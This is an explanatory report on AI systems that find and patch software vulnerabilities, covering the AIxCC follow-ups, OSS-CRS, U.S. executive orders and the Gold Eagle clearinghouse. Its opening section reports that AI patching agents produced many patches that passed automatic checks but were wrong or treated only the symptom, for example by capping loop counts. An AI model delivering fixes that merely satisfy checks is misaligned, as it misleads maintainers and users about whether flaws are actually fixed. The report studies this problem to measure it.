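Zhang and colleagues measured how often "plausible" patches are wrong by giving the 63 planted vulnerabilities to two patching agents and having people review the results. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, produced 53 patches that passed all the automatic checks, and 20 of them (38 percent) were wrong. MultiRetrieval, one of Team Atlanta's agents, produced 57 such patches, and 26 of them (46 percent) were wrong.

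One of the wrong patches was for Apache Commons Compress, a Java library for archive files. An archive can contain symbolic links, which are entries that point to another location, and an attacker can use them to reach files outside the folder where the archive is being unpacked. A correct patch would check where each link leads without changing the link. The agent's patch rewrote relative links, such as "the file next to this one," as full paths. This stopped the attack, but the links would break if a user moved the folder after unpacking the archive, and no test checked for that.

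Other patches treated only the symptom. When a program was stuck in an infinite loop, the agents often added a fixed limit on the number of repetitions without fixing the cause. Some fixes closed one route to a flaw but not the others, and one introduced a memory leak.

Among the better finalists, 84 percent of Team Atlanta's patches and 79 percent of Trail of Bits' were judged correct. All of Shellphish's patches were correct, but it submitted only 11. Before submitting a patch, its system waited at least an hour and fuzzed the patched program for five minutes. Theori and Fuzzing Brain had the lowest accuracy among the teams that submitted many patches. Most of their errors came in bursts on one or two challenges, probably because their systems generated patches in parallel without adequately removing duplicates. The more accurate systems tended to test a patch against several proofs of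 vulnerability, fuzz the repaired program, or have a model review failed attempts.

These rates are for models from mid-2025, such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini, and later models may do better. But a larger review suggests that the problem outlasted the contest. *From AIxCC to OpenSSF* (Diecks, 2026) reports that the team behind OSS-CRS, a follow-up project to the contest, examined 630 AI-generated patches by hand and found that 20 to 40 percent were wrong, although all the wrong ones had passed automatic checks. Choosing among patches from several systems worked at least as well as using the best single system, but the team still saw a need for human review.

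### After the contest

Four teams released their systems as open-source software on the day of the announcement, and the other three released theirs later. DARPA and ARPA-H also offered $1.4 million to finalists that used their technology on software important to critical infrastructure. ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI's power to secure America's health care* says this software was to include hospital systems.

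*OSS-CRS* (Chin, Kim and colleagues, March 2026) reported that all seven released systems were "largely unusable outside their original teams." Each depended on the contest's cloud environment, which the organizers had shut down. Team Atlanta's system, Atlantis, needed more than 20 virtual machines and 42 tebibytes of storage. Every team had also built its own tools for tasks such as tracking model spending, and none had made its components easy to separate, so it was hard to combine one team's fuzzer with another's patcher.

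"All seven" was an overstatement. Chin and colleagues themselves reported that three teams had since released versions that could run on a single machine, and that a fourth had published instructions for doing so. The abstract of the August 2026 version, published by USENIX (2026), changes the claim to "the majority."

OSS-CRS, the framework that Chin and colleagues built, runs these systems without the contest's cloud. The researchers, some of them members of Team Atlanta, moved three of Atlantis's bug-finding components to it, which took about one to four days each. They ran the components on eight open-source projects using one 32-core machine, limiting each run to 24 hours and $50 in model use. The March version reports ten previously unknown bugs. Maintainers had fixed three and confirmed a fourth, and the other six awaited a response. The August abstract lowers the count to seven bugs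 in six projects and reports that the framework now includes components from every finalist.

The project moved to the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF) in April 2026. One of its aims is to have people check findings and patches before they reach maintainers, many of whom already receive more AI-written reports than they can handle. Chin and colleagues cite the data-transfer project curl, which closed its bug bounty after unconfirmed reports overwhelmed its reviewers. The maintainers of FFmpeg, a video tool, objected when Google reported valid bugs to them without supplying patches.

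Later results show more fixes reaching real projects. According to Woeste, Fuzzing Brain's system found 62 vulnerabilities in 26 projects, and maintainers had confirmed 43 of them and patched 36. Team Atlanta used OSS-CRS to find 25 vulnerabilities in 16 projects. Nine of those vulnerabilities had fixes, and eight more had fixes on the way. In both cases, the systems' developers ran the searches and reported what they found. The figures count fixes made in the projects' source code, and users still have to install them.

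Teams had won $830,000 of the $1.4 million available in adoption prizes when the prizes ended in March 2026, Cybersecurity Dive reported. Each team could earn up to $10,000 per project and $200,000 in total. Together the teams had found 83 vulnerabilities in more than 30 projects, including Android, Linux and SQLite.

Operators of critical infrastructure were slower to take part. Theori, which now sells its system as Xint, had signed agreements with "fewer than five" of them. Tyler Nighswander, a researcher there, told Cybersecurity Dive that some operators did not see how the tools would fit their equipment, some thought their own security staff were enough, and others could not get permission. Many also run customized equipment on which patches are hard to test and sometimes impossible to install.

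The clearest use in health care is a partnership between Trail of Bits and the Department of Health and Human Services to look for flaws in medical devices. Michael Brown, the company's principal security engineer, said it had fixed many vulnerabilities by working with health care providers and their suppliers. But Trail of Bits had to build a new system for the work because its contest entry, Buttercup, had worked from source code, and device software usually comes as compiled code.

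## Federal policy from the 2025 orders to the Gold Eagle clearinghouse

President Biden issued *Executive Order 14144* (Federal Register, 2025) on 16 January 2025, four days before leaving office and while the AI Cyber Challenge was still under way. The order gave the Energy Department 180 days from the end of the contest to start a pilot in the energy industry with DARPA and Homeland Security. The pilot could cover vulnerability detection, automatic patch management and the detection of malicious activity, including on industrial equipment. The order also required the Defense Department to set up a program to use advanced AI models for cyber defense.

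President Trump rescinded Order 14110, the source of the 2023–2024 pilots, on 20 January 2025. On 6 June, 20 days before the contest's final round, he signed Order 14306, which amended Biden's January order. Crowell & Moring's *Trump Administration Cyber Executive Order Revises Prior Administrations’ Requirements* (2025) lists the energy pilot and the Defense program among the deletions, along with research priorities such as the security of AI-generated code. The administration said it was refocusing the work on "identifying and managing vulnerabilities, rather than censorship," which does not explain why it cut a pilot that was partly about finding vulnerabilities.

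The AI section of Order 14306 (Federal Register, 2025) still opens with the statement that AI could transform cyber defense by rapidly identifying vulnerabilities and automating the defense itself, but the duties that remained were smaller. By 1 November 2025, agencies had to open existing cyber defense datasets to academic researchers as far as they could, and cover flaws in AI systems in their normal procedures for handling vulnerabilities. A separate section gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology until 2 September to publish guidance on installing patches securely and reliably, a step both DARPA contests had left out.

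The administration released its AI Action Plan on 23 July 2025. The plan argued that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money for security and that AI could give them good defensive tools. It also warned that attackers can hack or manipulate AI systems, as CyberScoop's *Trump AI plan pushes critical infrastructure to use AI for cyber defense* noted. It therefore proposed guidance for companies on AI-specific flaws, such as corrupted training data. R Street Institute's *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan* describes two more proposals: a center for sharing information on AI-related threats across infrastructure sectors, and an update of CISA's instructions for responding to incidents and vulnerabilities.

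The plan set no deadlines or budgets for these measures. In June 2026, Trump signed Order 14409, which instructed agencies to act on the plan's argument about poorly funded operators. The order also created a vulnerability clearinghouse that does part of the information sharing, but it handles individual software flaws, which is a narrower job than the one proposed for the center.

### New models and Order 14409

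By then, commercial models were finding many software flaws. In spring 2026 Anthropic introduced Mythos, a language model with advanced hacking skills. It at first limited access to selected organizations, including large banks, so that they could search their own software for flaws before attackers had a similar model. By July, Anthropic's public dashboard listed nearly 1,600 valid bugs that the company had reported, according to Luta Security, which advises on vulnerability disclosure.

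Attackers were also using AI. In written testimony for a House hearing on 4 June, Google (2026) reported finding a criminal who had used AI to develop a zero-day exploit. The company expected a "deluge of vulnerabilities."

Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026) on 2 June 2026, and much of it concerns defensive tools. It gave CISA 30 days to issue directives to civilian agencies, expand federal services that strengthen AI defenses, and help others obtain defensive tools. Under the order, operators such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities should get access to them, including to the most capable models where appropriate. The White House budget office had to check whether existing grant programs could pay for work on AI vulnerability detection.

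A second part covers early access to new models. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic intelligence and protects classified systems, decides which models are good enough at hacking to count as "covered frontier models." Their developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners, and can work with the government to choose those partners. Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026) reported that earlier drafts had set the period at 90 days.

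Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly bars using this section to create a licensing requirement. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that this approach could leave gaps if a major developer declined to take part or if 30 days was too short to identify the risks.

In June the government also forced Anthropic to take Mythos and another model, Claude Fable 5, offline over security concerns, then relaxed the order weeks later, according to The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities*. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* criticized the government for putting such restrictions ahead of help for infrastructure operators. Taking a model offline may delay attackers, but it also prevents defenders from using it.

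### How Gold Eagle works

Order 14409 also gave the Treasury 30 days to form a clearinghouse with the NSA, CISA, the AI industry and infrastructure operators. The administration announced it on 14 July 2026 under the name Gold Eagle. The White House (2026) said Gold Eagle was already receiving and prioritizing vulnerabilities from across industries.

Gold Eagle works inside an existing system, the Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment (VINCE). Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute runs VINCE, and CISA uses it for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which a finder reports a flaw privately so that the software's owner can fix it before the details become public. Gold Eagle adds software meant to handle the much larger number of reports that AI produces.

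Suppose three banks taking part in Gold Eagle use the same open-source library, and each plans to search it for flaws with an AI model. Gold Eagle can coordinate their searches so that they do not repeat each other's work. The order calls this "deconflicting" scans. If two banks still report the same flaw, the clearinghouse checks that it is real, merges the duplicates, and ranks it against other flaws awaiting attention. The library's maintainers should then receive one confirmed report instead of several unverified ones. Once there is a patch, the clearinghouse is supposed to help it reach other companies that use the library.

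People still make some of these decisions. A spokesman for the institute told Cybersecurity Dive in August that automation and AI would analyze and rank the reports before passing them to the CERT Coordination Center, the institute's disclosure team. That team then decides whether to coordinate a disclosure. A White House official told reporters that engineers from government and industry were also helping prioritize and fix flaws. At the launch, the administrators were still building a way to distribute information about unpatched vulnerabilities without leaking it.

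Gold Eagle cannot order a company to fix anything, as SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026) explained. Order 14409 also sets no deadline for telling a company that its software has a flaw. In *When AI Finds a Software Flaw*, Schlangen (2026) asks who decides when to tell the company.

The Treasury houses the clearinghouse, with support from CISA and the Pentagon. At the launch, the administration had not said which agency would run it day to day. A month later, a CISA fact sheet described CISA as helping to run it. Critics objected to the Treasury's role. Katie Moussouris, who heads Luta Security, told Cybersecurity Dive that researchers and software companies had trusted the CERT Coordination Center for decades and had working relationships with CISA, but none with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, the chief security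 officer of Corridor, a company that secures AI-written code, saw no need for a new body. He wanted the government to rehire staff at CISA, which Congress had already assigned to raise awareness of vulnerabilities.

Shane Barney, a former federal security official, said in GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense* that firms might hesitate to report flaws that had no fix yet, because the government had given little detail about their legal protection. The law firm Wiley, in its client alert *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026), advised companies to look first to the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which limits liability for sharing information about threats and defenses. As of early September, that law was due to expire at the end of the month. The White House official had said at the launch that Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally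 challenged" without it.

As of early December 2026, the government does not appear to have published any count of the flaws Gold Eagle has confirmed, the duplicates it has removed or the patches it has helped distribute. In August, Moussouris had urged the government to record a baseline so that people could later judge whether the clearinghouse helped.

### The case for searching first

Supporters of AI defense argue that defenders can use the same models as attackers but have better information. A company has its own source code, test suite and records of where each program runs, while an outsider may have only the finished product. Searching also seems fairly cheap, judging by the small model budgets in the OSS-CRS runs. When a search of an open-source library leads to a fix, every product that uses the library can benefit.

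The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026) gives a long-term version of this argument. It says AI could eventually allow a shift from occasional security checks to continuous defense, in which finding flaws, patching them, detecting threats and responding to incidents all inform one another. It also predicts that risks will rise in the near term. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* likewise predicts that attackers will soon have models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, and argues that every organization should therefore find and patch its own flaws now.

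A clearinghouse could help the smallest operators most, since they seldom have staff who can judge a technical report. Bob Costello, CISA's former chief information officer, made this argument about local governments to GovCIO. Dan Lorenc, chief executive of the software security company Chainguard, thought government had an important role in telling people about a flaw and how to respond. For equipment that cannot be patched, the advice might be to isolate it from the network.

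Lorenc also thought worries about false reports were becoming outdated, because organizations had become much better at using Mythos and similar models to tell real flaws from false reports. That would help maintainers who receive too many reports, but they would still have to fix the real flaws.

### Patching speed

Many critics accept that AI can find real vulnerabilities but object that people cannot fix them as quickly. When Moussouris wrote about Anthropic's dashboard in July, it listed nearly 1,600 valid bugs, of which owners had patched 97, about 6 percent. She also noted that one count of fixes had not changed since 22 May, which could mean that repairs had stalled or that Anthropic had stopped updating the page. She took the unchanged count as evidence of how much human work is needed to fix a flaw after it is found.

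At the Black Hat security conference in August, CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, called for "ruthless prioritization." After Order 14409, CISA directed civilian agencies to concentrate on flaws with demonstrable risk instead of treating all flaws equally. Miller (2026), in *Cyber experts warn AI is overwhelming their response to system flaws*, reported from Las Vegas that dealing with all the bugs AI had discovered would take vast amounts of time and resources. In practice, the government is therefore leaving some known flaws for later, which works only if it can predict which ones attackers will use.

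Some open-source projects have changed how long they keep flaws secret. GNOME, which develops a desktop for Linux, cut its limit from 90 days to 30 for bugs reported from 1 August 2026. Most maintainers who fix a bug within the secret period do so in the first 30 days, according to the announcement quoted in *Re: Some Changes to GNOME Security Tracking* (Obenour, 2026). GNOME's security team also stopped forwarding vulnerability reports to projects that ban AI-generated content. A shorter limit gives attackers less time to find the same flaw before users know about it, but the details may come out before slower maintainers have finished a fix.

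Valsorda (2026), a cryptography engineer who maintains open-source software, doubts that secrecy is still very useful. He argues that language models now match almost any security researcher and that attackers can ask one for a flaw instead of waiting for someone to publish it. In his view, the hard part is working out which of a model's many suggested flaws are real, and attackers probably face the same problem, although they need only one real flaw.

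Limited funding restricts how much the clearinghouse can help. Order 14409 depends on funds that Congress has already approved, and the Congressional Research Service found that the Treasury had not specifically requested money for Gold Eagle in its 2027 budget. Moussouris told Cybersecurity Dive that the CERT Coordination Center did not have enough analysts for a program of this size, so reports could wait weeks or months. A backlog would also be dangerous, because a central store of unpatched vulnerabilities would attract criminals and foreign governments, and more vulnerabilities would accumulate there the longer reports waited.

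Most people will also keep reporting flaws directly to the software's owner. Moussouris pointed out that Gold Eagle can prevent duplicate scanning only among its own participants, and thought coordinating federal agencies' scans was a more realistic goal. Industry has started its own coordination projects, including Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat, Akrites from the Linux Foundation and Athena from Chainguard. It is unclear how Gold Eagle will work with them, although Lorenc said he and others running such projects hoped to cooperate with it.

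### How long a head start lasts

Early access helps defenders only if they finish their repairs before attackers get comparable models. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated how far models that anyone can download trail the best closed ones. Once a model's weights are public, its developer cannot cut off a user who misuses it. For this reason, the National Academies expect limits on access to be neither comprehensive nor durable, and conclude that long-term security will depend more on resilience.

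If the gap stays the same, a defender who gets a new model at its release has about half a year before attackers can download something similar. If finding a flaw takes one month and the maintainers need two more to patch it, a hospital that installs updates every month would be protected from that flaw in time, but a utility that can stop its equipment only once a year might not be.

The head start of six to seven months is not guaranteed, however, because some attackers already use commercial models. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a November assessment by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditing agency, describes a February 2026 attack in which someone with little skill used several commercial AI services to break into devices. Finding and patching software flaws would not have stopped the attack, which relied on stolen credentials, weak passwords and the absence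 of a second login check.

### What the exploitation data can show

Cybersecurity Dive cited a March 2026 figure from Mandiant, a Google-owned company that investigates breaches, that attackers start exploiting a flaw an average of seven days before the vendor releases a patch. When that happens, installing patches faster can't prevent the first attacks. Someone has to find and fix the flaw earlier, which supports the argument for searching for flaws first.

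But an average can hide large differences between flaws. If attackers used one flaw 40 days before its patch and three others four days after theirs, the average would be seven days before the patch, even though faster installation could have helped with three of the four. Such figures also cover only flaws known to have been exploited.

They also cannot show how much of the speed comes from AI. An investigator can often establish when an attack happened without learning whether a person or a model wrote the exploit. Earlier exploitation could also reflect more skilled attackers or better detection of attacks that investigators used to miss. The number of exploited flaws could rise simply because people disclose more flaws. Google's criminal case is evidence that attackers have used AI to exploit a zero-day, but one case is not enough to estimate how often this happens.

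GAO concluded that AI strengthens both attackers and defenders, and it did not say that either side was ahead. Experts told the agency that no widely accepted criteria exist for assessing what generative AI can do in attack or defense, and several called insufficient data sharing a major obstacle. GAO listed 16 policy options, including better sharing of threat information and more environments for testing AI. Other options would have organizations check the output of AI security tools before and during use, and require a person to authorize consequential actions.
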